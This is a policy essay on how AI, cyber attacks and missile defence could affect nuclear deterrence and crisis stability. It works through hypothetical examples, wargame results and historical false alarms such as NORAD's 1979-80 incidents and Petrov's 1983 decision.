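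AI progress in 2026 has strengthened the first part of Pimpale's argument. As Pimpale notes, OpenAI has used AI to make discoveries in mathematics and physics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. AI may therefore solve signal-processing problems that human experts have not.

But the scenario also requires a large and lasting lead in AI, and there is less evidence for that. The best openly available Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, while a fleet of satellites takes years to build. The United States plans to launch the first satellite in its radar constellation in 2028. A rival with slightly weaker AI would have time to see the satellites going up and use its own models to design decoys.

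The greater danger within the next few years is an advance in software that makes better use of data a state already collects. As Winter-Levy points out, a rival might not notice such a breakthrough, so it would have no reason to adapt. A lead of a few months could then matter. But the software would have to find both launchers and submarines at once, and leaders would have to trust it without a realistic test.

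Gottemoeller expects the major powers to stay close together in the race and eventually become equally vulnerable, which she calls "transparency parity". She suggests that this parity might be stabilising, but warns that each side would then face pressure to use all its weapons or lose them. This pressure would probably outweigh any stabilising effect, because each side's threshold for striking first would fall.

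### China as the hard case

Russia has a large and varied arsenal, so a small improvement in tracking would not let a rival disarm it. China is a harder test of the first premise because for decades it kept a small force and accepted some doubt about whether any of it would survive a first strike.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three. Wu concluded that China needs very little to feel that it can deter an attack. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu explains that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", the attacker's doubt that a strike would succeed completely. But a little doubt is not always enough, as the Soviet Union's nuclear threats against China in 1969 showed.

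In a talk, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could make China's deterrent weaker than it was in 2010, given China's wealth and technical skill. This is only modestly reassuring, because Chinese retaliation was already uncertain in 2010.

CSIS reran Wu's model for 2025 and for a larger Chinese force in 2035. China is adding about 350 silos, but in the model, none survive an American strike today and only two or three survive in 2035, even if every new silo holds a missile with its warhead attached. Few mobile launchers survive an attack in peacetime, when most are in their garrisons. If China put its force on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Better surveillance affects the launcher results more than the silo results, which depend mainly on the accuracy of American warheads.

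CSIS sees China's submarines as adding little to the country's ability to retaliate. It describes them as far noisier than American and Russian ones and says their missiles can't reach most of the United States from protected waters. Stefanick reports more mixed evidence. Some Chinese sources claim that the submarines are about as quiet as older American attack submarines, and a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

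These estimates do not mean that the United States could safely attack China. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities. The United States would also need to hold back weapons to deter Russia. CSIS calculates that if the United States reserved half of its deployed arsenal, an attack on China would use up too many of the remaining weapons. Conventional cruise missiles could fill some of the gap, but they might run short in a war and can't reach the silo fields deep inside China.

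Wargames offer a more favourable view of China's nuclear expansion. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik 2023) describes two exercises that the Center for a New American Security held in 2022 about a war over Taiwan. The organisers concluded that China's larger and more varied arsenal had made its second strike more survivable. But wargames show how players use the forces they have, and are less reliable than models for estimating how many warheads would survive.

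In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider Web showed another way to attack nuclear forces. Ukrainian agents spent 18 months preparing to smuggle small drones into Russia in cargo trucks, then launched them at bombers on their airfields. The drones hit about 40 aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, experts think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of the strategic bombers Russia had ready to fly.

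Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers succeeded through secrecy and patience more than through search. The bombers stood in the open at bases that anyone could find on satellite images, so the Ukrainians could largely skip the difficult search that protects submarines and hidden launchers. Russia also kept its missiles, so the raid did not remove its second-strike capability. A similarly cheap attack from inside China might destroy many of its missile launchers in their garrisons before they dispersed, and radars designed to detect incoming missiles would not detect it.

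### How missile defence changes the number needed

Missile defence raises the number of weapons that must survive a first strike. Suppose Belmar can deter Arden only if 10 of its warheads would reach their targets. Without defences, 10 must survive the first strike. If Arden's interceptors stop half of the warheads Belmar launches in return, 20 must survive, and if the interceptors stop 90 percent, 100 must survive.

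Missile defence matters most to a state that expects few of its warheads to survive a first strike. If 30 Chinese warheads faced a defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and there would be a 4 percent chance that none did. If the defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none got through would be 74 percent. CSIS notes that 30 warheads is within the range of "limited" attacks that supporters of missile defence want future American systems to stop.

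No existing system comes close to such figures against a major power. An interceptor has to find and hit a warhead moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an American plan that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys if engineers had realistic training data. Rivals have a strong incentive to hide that data, and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

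Pimpale compares the cost of missiles with the cost of interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, and a country could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. That would be a hundredfold cut, whereas Pimpale predicts a tenfold cut for military hardware in general. A rival would also see the interceptors being launched and could turn to weapons that avoid them, such as Poseidon, Russia's planned nuclear-armed torpedo.

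Defences can also protect second-strike forces. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that cover only missile silos, which would help a state's forces survive without protecting its cities from retaliation.

How many warheads must survive to deter an attack is partly a political judgment. In the traditional view, losing even a few cities is so terrible that destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal brings no useful advantage. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Supporters of damage limitation, however, argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who agreed with them might consider a strike long before it could destroy the whole arsenal, and a rival would have to plan for such a president.

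### Why rivals expand and disperse their forces anyway

Belmar can't wait for proof that Arden's system works, because new launchers take years to build and Arden could install better software in secret. If Arden's system does destroy 98 percent of its targets, doubling Belmar's force from 50 launchers to 100 cuts the chance that none survives from 36 percent to 13 percent. If the system destroys only 40 percent, Belmar would have had 30 surviving launchers anyway, and now it has 60. Belmar's generals may consider the extra launchers reasonable insurance, but Arden's generals can't understand why their rival has doubled its arsenal.

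China may have expanded its nuclear arsenal partly because it feared that the United States could find and destroy its retaliatory forces. *Impact on Strategic Stability* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2018) reports that some Chinese strategists feared an American first strike could destroy their whole force. Cunningham and Fravel had already warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American capabilities might push China to expand its arsenal or adopt launch on warning. In 2019 American intelligence forecast that the arsenal would double within a decade, and Bracken suggested that Beijing might have understood how effective AI-directed searches were becoming. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank, also interprets the build-up as an attempt to secure a second-strike capability rather than gain superiority.

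These are outsiders' inferences, and the silos only partly fit them. A state worried only about surviving a first strike would not put so many missiles in places its rival can see. Silos make more sense if China intends to launch on warning, wants to force an attacker to use up warheads, or has other motives, such as prestige. Fear of better American targeting is probably one cause among several, and fear of AI is hard to separate from fear of accurate warheads and missile defence.

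Dispersing mobile missiles is quicker than building new weapons, but it may be more dangerous in a crisis. Bracken writes that no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their peacetime bases. Dispersal would protect the launchers, but the rival might take it as preparation for an attack. In the CSIS estimates, Chinese launchers survive much better on high alert than in their garrisons. This gives China a reason to disperse them early, and it gives an American president who is considering a strike a reason to order it before they leave.

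Dispersal also makes accidents more likely. Winter-Levy points out that launchers are more likely to crash when they drive faster, and that commanders who fear interception may use their radios less or let junior officers decide when to fire. Belmar would run these risks as soon as it believed Arden could find its launchers, even if Arden's software had never found one.

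## Cyber attack on nuclear command and control

Belmar can hide its launchers from Arden's missiles, but it can't retaliate unless an order to fire reaches the launcher crews. If Arden could block that order for a few hours, it would have more time to search for the launchers and would not need to destroy them all at once. Belmar's sensors, headquarters and radio links depend on computers, so Arden may try a cyber attack, which damages, alters or cuts off a rival's data.

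Doubts about whether orders would reach nuclear forces predate the threat of cyber attack. According to a declassified history cited in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), a US Air Force group reported in 1979 that warning and communications systems were "fragile". Two years later, a Pentagon study found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack and stay in contact with their nuclear forces.

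### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Engineers and officers use "positive control" for the features that serve the first requirement and "negative control" for those that serve the second, as *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* explains (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023).

Preventing unauthorized launches conflicts with guaranteeing retaliation. If Belmar's missiles can't launch without codes from two officials in the capital, no rogue crew can start a war, but one warhead on the capital might prevent any retaliation. If every crew holds the codes, Belmar can always retaliate, but any of 50 crews could fire without permission. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes how states try to manage this conflict with redundant communications, contingency plans and drills.

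A cyber intruder could keep nuclear weapons from working by blinding the sensors that detect an attack, blocking the launch order or interfering with a missile's guidance. An intruder could also cause an unintended launch by sending a false order or by creating a false warning that leads to a real order.

Few governments would want to set off a rival's weapons, so the greater danger of an unwanted launch probably comes from the victim's own precautions against cyber attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that a state might remove the electronic locks on its warheads for fear that hackers could jam them, or give junior officers authority to fire in case the network fails. Both steps would help preserve the state's ability to retaliate, but they would also make unauthorised use easier.

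There is some evidence that states plan such attacks. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, East German documents about Canopy Wing, the American programme against Soviet military command, describe plans to block communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay assume that the United States has since added cyber operations to these methods. That is a reasonable guess, but the details of Canopy Wing remain sketchy.

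### An advantage that its owner can't reveal

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that secret access to a rival's nuclear command makes war more likely in a crisis. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides agree on what a war would do to them. States can show off their missiles, because a rival who has seen them still can't stop them all.
2. Access to a computer network is different. Arden can't prove that it is inside without helping Belmar to repair the flaw, so it can't use the access as a threat.
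3. Arden keeps quiet, and Belmar goes on trusting a deterrent that may not work.
4. In a crisis, Arden knows that it is stronger than Belmar thinks, while Belmar believes its retaliation is secure. Each expects the other to back down, so both take greater risks.

Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, an extreme case of the choice between concealing and revealing a capability. Most earlier writers had worried that a government would discover an attack on its command system and fire its nuclear weapons while it still could. Gartzke and Lindsay think an undiscovered attack is more dangerous, because a government that learns of its weakness might decide to compromise.

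The first step is the most doubtful. States parade their missiles but hide their submarines and mobile launchers, so rivals have never fully agreed about the nuclear balance. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear forces are only relatively transparent. They also accept exceptions to the second step, because some intrusions might take days to remove. In that time Arden could reveal its access and demand concessions, though Belmar could break its promises once it had repaired the network.

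### A crisis with an 80 percent chance of success

Suppose Arden's intelligence service has access to the network that carries Belmar's launch orders. It estimates an 80 percent chance that it can block those orders long enough for Arden's missiles to destroy most of Belmar's forces. Arden's losses are those of a state that can disarm its rival if the block works, and those of a state facing secure retaliation if it fails. As before, the threshold is how likely a Belmar attack must seem before Arden strikes first.

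| Chance that the access works | Arden's expected loss if it alone strikes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 35 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.33 |

The two countries are again in dispute over the province. Belmar disperses its launchers, hoping to frighten Arden into giving way, but does not intend to attack. Its advisers expect Arden to conclude that there is a 60 percent chance of attack. They consider this safe because they think Arden's threshold for striking is 97 percent. Their calculation is correct given what they know, since Arden's expected loss would be 60 if it waited and 96 if it struck.

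Arden's leaders do put the chance of attack at 60 percent. But they know about the access, so they calculate an expected loss of 54 from striking, and they strike. Belmar's action would have been fairly safe if its beliefs about Arden had been correct.

Arden would have lost only 10 by giving up the province. But each government expected the other to concede throughout the crisis, so neither made an offer until Arden was too afraid to rely on one. Arden could also have shown Belmar the access. Belmar's engineers would then have closed it, and Arden's threshold would have returned to 0.97. That would have made war less likely, but Arden's leaders would have had to give up what they saw as their best protection just when they most expected an attack.

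The 80 percent figure is only an estimate. Acton notes that the attacker usually can't test a cyber weapon on its real target, and that a simulation is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it. If the true chance were 50 percent, Arden's expected loss from striking would be 70 instead of 54, and Arden should have waited.

### When the victim finds an intruder

The outcome also depends on what Belmar detects. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possibilities roughly as follows.

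| What Belmar detects | If there is no intrusion | If there is an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| An intrusion it can't repair | Arden can bluff, or Belmar may fire early | Arden can coerce, or Belmar may fire early |
| An intrusion it has repaired | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Belmar can wrongly conclude that its systems were hacked if its security software makes a mistake or Arden plants misleading signs. Even a successful repair doesn't undo all the harm, because Belmar now has evidence of Arden's hostility.

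Gartzke and Lindsay consider a crisis most dangerous when it is between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state can probably break into the weaker one's nuclear command and control, and the weaker one probably won't notice. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that unequal strength can help keep the peace, but their model assumes that each side knows what the other would lose in a war, which is no longer true when one side has secret access.

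Belmar may also misunderstand an intrusion it finds. Arden might have entered the network only to see whether Belmar was preparing to launch, which is a defensive purpose. Acton explains that working out what an intruder's software does can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if Belmar established that the software could only copy data, Arden might later use the same security flaw for sabotage, or use the stolen data to find launchers. Discovering an intruder causes more alarm than a spy satellite does because it proves that some of Belmar's defences have failed, whereas Belmar can't tell whether a satellite has seen through its camouflage.

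*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this problem between the United States and China by comparing their leaders' views and military practices. It concludes that the risk of escalation in a future crisis cannot be dismissed, although some scholars have found little evidence that cyber capabilities affect conflicts between states.

Belmar might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it found that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Acton, officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

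Belmar can also become afraid without finding anything. A skilled intruder leaves few traces, so a government that believes its rival has excellent hackers may suspect an attack when everything seems normal. If an old radio link then fails, the officers responsible for maintaining it have a reason to blame Arden.

### Attacks on shared systems

Nuclear and conventional forces can share systems, which is known as entanglement. A cyber attack or missile aimed at something else can therefore hit nuclear command. The United States, for example, has early-warning and communications systems that support both nuclear and conventional operations.

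Suppose Arden and Belmar are fighting a conventional war, and Arden disables a radar that Belmar uses both to help shoot down Arden's bombers and to detect nuclear missiles. Arden sees the attack as an ordinary act of war, but *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) identifies three ways such an attack could lead towards nuclear use.

Belmar might fear that it is losing its ability to retaliate, and respond by firing while it still can or by dispersing its missiles and making threats. This is known as crisis instability. Belmar might also be confident that its forces would survive but think Arden is blinding it in preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Or Belmar might plan to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying as many of Arden's weapons as it can. Because this plan depends on the radar, losing the radar creates pressure to act before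 the chance disappears, a problem Acton calls the damage-limitation window.

All three are forms of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect its rival to see the act as escalatory. Misinterpreted warning matters particularly for the United States, which does not fear being completely disarmed. If American officials thought Russia was attacking their early-warning system, they might conclude that Moscow wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear launch. American policy has explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command.

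The damage-limitation window can be dangerous even if the planned strike would fail. In a later preface, Acton stressed that the United States can't remove China's or Russia's ability to retaliate. But political leaders may not understand how little a damage-limiting strike would achieve, and so may be reluctant to lose the option.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject this argument. They consider it illogical to think that a state must use its weapons or lose them, and point out that states have often used dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. Ukraine's drone raid on Russia's strategic bombers in 2025 gives their view some support, because Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so Russia had no reason to read the raid as the start of a disarming strike. There is little historical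 evidence about the case that most concerns Acton, a major conventional war in which nuclear powers attack each other's warning and command systems.

### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people behave when they have access to a rival's nuclear command, or know that a rival has access to theirs. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part online or at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. About 71 percent were American, and most were senior professionals. Only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise, and a similar share claimed cyber expertise.

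Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In the first round, an equally strong nuclear neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled there. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

The researchers randomly gave each team access to the neighbour's nuclear command, a weakness in its own, both or neither. They described the access and the weakness in almost the same words. The cyber attack was highly likely to succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long.

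| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, round 1 | Used its access, round 2 | Used nuclear weapons, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access and a weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first round, and only teams with access used them in the second. Access also encouraged teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes. In the second round, 43 teams planned a counterforce campaign, and all but four of them included a cyber attack on nuclear command. Just over 30 percent of the teams without access planned such an attack too. Players seemed to trust their own cyber weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although they had read the same warnings about both.

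Knowing about a weakness mostly made teams more cautious. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60 percent in the first round and 48 percent in the second thought the weakness had led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. But several teams responded by automating retaliation or letting lower commanders order it. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, even if there had been no nuclear attack.

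These results support part of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. Teams with secret access became bolder, and teams that knew about their own weakness became more careful instead of rushing to fire. But no live opponent reacted to the teams' choices, so the wargame did not test what would happen when a bold intruder meets a rival that wrongly thinks its command system is safe.

The wargame has other limitations. The four groups probably had fewer than 30 teams each, so the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons amounts to about six teams. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon much more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to test whether even an extreme capability would cause pre-emption. The wargame therefore can't show how often leaders would have such a capability or believe in it.

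### How hard nuclear command is to reach

Many specialists doubt that anyone could obtain access like Arden's. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), three Russian experts judged that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces are probably not vulnerable to cyber attack, because they are isolated and highly protected. Many American systems are also old and analogue, which leaves a hacker less to exploit. Lindsay, who takes the threat seriously, says the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated".

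Even a successful cyber attack would probably not prevent retaliation permanently. Nuclear states have several communications systems, and an attack that disables one may not affect another. Given enough time, these states could also pass orders without electronics. Acton therefore dismisses a permanent "kill switch" as fanciful and thinks a cyber attack could at best act as a "pause button". A pause is useful only to an attacker that can destroy the rival's forces before it ends, and that attacker would still face all the difficulties of finding launchers and submarines.

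This is a strong reply to the claim that hackers could disarm a major nuclear power, but it gives less assurance that command systems are safe. The Stuxnet software, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged equipment at an Iranian enrichment plant whose computers were not connected to outside networks. Another Russian scholar quoted by Acton thinks cyber weapons could paralyse his country's whole command system. According to the Carnegie study itself, the radio links to early-warning satellites are more vulnerable than the command systems, and disabling the links or using them to create a false alarm could start a war.

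Old equipment offers only temporary protection. The United States began a modernisation programme in 2017 that set aside more than $77 billion to replace analogue command systems with digital ones. Wehsener and colleagues expect the upgrades to introduce new weaknesses, and recommend that operators assume intruders are already inside the systems.

A network's shape partly determines how hard it is to break into. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) compares networks built around a few large hubs with networks of many small points joined by many routes. Hub networks are efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can cripple them. Networks with many routes survive the loss of several points, but they cost more and are harder to control.

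A state wants very few people to be able to order a nuclear launch, so its nuclear command has few centres and few links between them. Schneider considers these centres the hardest targets for a cyber attack and also the most dangerous, because an attacker that got in would have the greatest incentive to strike first.

### What AI changes

An AI model that can write and test software can also look for flaws in it, which helps attackers break in and defenders repair the same flaws. The defender has some advantages because it owns the software and can search all of it in peacetime. But a nuclear command must test every change before relying on it, so AI may find flaws faster than the command can safely repair them.

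Faster repair can leave the attacker with false confidence in its access. Suppose Belmar's new AI tools have a 20 percent chance each month of finding and closing the flaw that Arden depends on. After six months, there is a 26 percent chance that the flaw is still open, so the chance that Arden's access works has fallen from 80 percent to 21 percent. Arden's threshold should now rise from 0.52 to 0.88, but if Arden hasn't checked its access, because checking might expose the intrusion, its leaders will still act on the lower threshold. If they know how quickly Belmar makes repairs, they have a different reason to hurry, since they may lose the access before the crisis ends.

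AI can also make a state fear a cyber attack that never happened. If Belmar's leaders read that the latest models are excellent at finding software flaws, they may assume that Arden has used such a model against their nuclear command system. Belmar's own AI tools might find and repair dozens of flaws, but they can't prove that none remain.

Schneider sees both a benefit and a new weakness in changes to warning and intelligence. States used to rely on a few satellites for warning of a missile launch. They now collect data from many sensors, and AI can help keep the picture accurate when some of them fail, so an attacker would have to disable or deceive many sensors at once. But all this data goes to a few processing centres, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces and so become valuable targets in any war.

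An intruder in a nuclear command centre could do more harm by altering data than by shutting the centre down. Operators notice a shutdown and can switch to backups, but they may not notice false data. AI gives an intruder more to corrupt, including a model's training data and the inputs it receives during a crisis. Schneider considers attacks on data more likely and more dangerous than attacks that disable a command centre.

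Even minor corruption could undermine trust in the model. Suppose Belmar's officers discover that someone has altered three satellite images out of several thousand. They can't trace how the images affected the model's assessment, so they no longer know whether to trust any of its output about Arden's missiles. Wehsener and colleagues warn that this loss of trust could paralyse decision-makers or lead to inadvertent escalation. People may be more careful than this suggests. Schneider finds that they have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber attack. But the same caution could lead Belmar's officers to dismiss a real warning.

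## Early warning, false alarms and trust in machines

When their screens show incoming missiles, Belmar's officers can believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one. AI may make alarms more accurate, but it may also change how readily people believe them.

### Two kinds of error

A warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). Schelling pointed out that reducing one error usually increases the other. Infrared satellites face this problem because some natural events give off heat like that of a rocket motor. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called balancing the two errors "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To reduce both at once, engineers need more information, such as a sharper image or a second sensor that works differently.

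Hart and Goldwater report that American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about harmless heat sources, adjustments to sensors and similar events. They held another 147, about two a week, about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in this period led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

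### The chance that an alarm is real

Suppose the chance of an attack on Belmar is 1 in 10,000 on any given day. Belmar's system detects 99 percent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. In a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

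In general, if *a* is the chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

*a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)*

| Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

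If AI cut false alarms tenfold, about half of all alarms would be real attacks. A crisis that raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100 would increase that share by more than the AI would, without any change to the system.

Engineers can estimate how often a system raises false alarms, but nobody can measure the chance of an attack. A guess of 1 in 10,000 a day is pessimistic, since it adds up to about 3.6 percent a year. If the true figure were one in a million a day, an alarm from the improved system would be real only 1 percent of the time. Leaders who misjudged their rival's intentions and assumed 1 in 10,000 would think it was 50 percent.

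### How a better system could raise the risk

The daily chance of a mistaken war is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that leaders act on it. Suppose Belmar's old system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, and its leaders would act on 1 percent of false alarms. The daily risk of a mistaken war is then 1 in 100,000. A new system with a tenth as many false alarms cuts that risk to 1 in a million if the leaders behave as before. If they act on 10 percent of its false alarms, the risk is 1 in 100,000 again, and if they act on 20 percent, it is 1 in 50,000, double the original risk. The better system makes a mistaken war more likely if leaders become more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm.

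An alarm from the new system is about five and a half times as likely to be real as one from the old system. If leaders became readier to act only in that proportion, the risk of starting a war by mistake would fall by almost half, but people who decide by a threshold don't adjust in proportion. In the earlier model, a government that believed it could disarm its rival would strike once it put the chance of attack above one in three. It would ignore the old system's alarms, which have a 9 percent chance of being real, and act on every alarm from the new one, which has a 50 percent chance. Its risk of starting a war by mistake would rise from nothing to 1 in 10,000 a day.

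A government that faced secure retaliation would need to be 97 percent sure that an alarm was real before acting on it, so it would ignore alarms from both systems in normal times. In a crisis, the improvement raises the chance that an alarm is real from 91 percent to 99 percent, which exceeds the threshold. Leaders who are right about the crisis will usually be right about the alarm, but if they have exaggerated the danger, the better system will make them more confident in an alarm that is less likely to be real than they think.

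### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. One post was the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system. The displays had all the signs of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

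On November 9, 1979, software for testing NORAD's computers fed a simulated Soviet attack, designed to look real, into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The satellites showed no missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

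The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, and sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's command post received different numbers. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were seeing different attacks.

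A faulty chip had caused the alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the error. GAO, the audit office of Congress, said in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents and that the repairs and changes cost over $16 million.

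One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. He was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June much better, but the memoir that tells the story attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November, so the memoir may combine the two events.

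Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO said the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting bomber engines is far short of launching missiles. But Hart and Goldwater's conclusion depends partly on luck. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the predicted path of one was unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have shown real missiles during the false alarm.

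A false alarm can also frighten the other side. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An official hoped that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

### Petrov's decision

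Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high political tension, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The Oko warning system reported one American missile and then four more.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight glinting off cloud tops. Petrov was later reprimanded for not filling in his logbook.

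Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm holds even if the crisis had made an attack quite likely. Suppose 100 of 110 alarms, or 91 percent, are real. Suppose also that only 2 of the 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while 5 of the 10 false alarms would show five. An alarm showing five missiles then has only a 2 in 7 chance of being real, or 29 percent. Petrov drew on his knowledge of American strategy, which was not in the satellite data.

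Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is possible, but Petrov could only report an attack, not order a response. For war to follow, his superiors would also have had to believe his report while the radars continued to show nothing.

### Whether AI would have helped

The table covers the four alarms that led to threat assessment conferences, and Petrov's.

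| Date | Cause | Whether AI would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit | Probably, by matching its path to known objects |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack reached the live displays | Only by checking the raw sensor data |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarines launched training missiles | Perhaps, by predicting the impact area better |
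| 3 June 1980 | A chip changed messages after the analysis | Not if it was in the analysis computer |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds resembled missile launches | Probably, if its training data included such reflections |

AI is most promising where a sensor has picked up something real and the computer has misidentified it. It would have been least useful in June 1980, when the error occurred after the analysis. NORAD fixed that problem with simpler measures, including a display of outgoing messages and a program that checked each message against its source.

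The November 1979 alarm, which was caused by a simulated attack, is the most worrying case for AI. A model trained on simulated attacks and given only the processed data would probably have classified it as an attack with high confidence.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Engineers would have to train warning algorithms partly on simulations, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack. They have real launch data from decades of missile tests and space flights, which can teach a model what a rocket looks like, but not how a real attack differs from an exercise, a single accidental launch or a failing sensor. For that, the model depends on the simulation designers' assumptions about an attack. If a rival attacks differently, the model could miss it. Testing the model on more simulations from the same designers would not reveal the problem.

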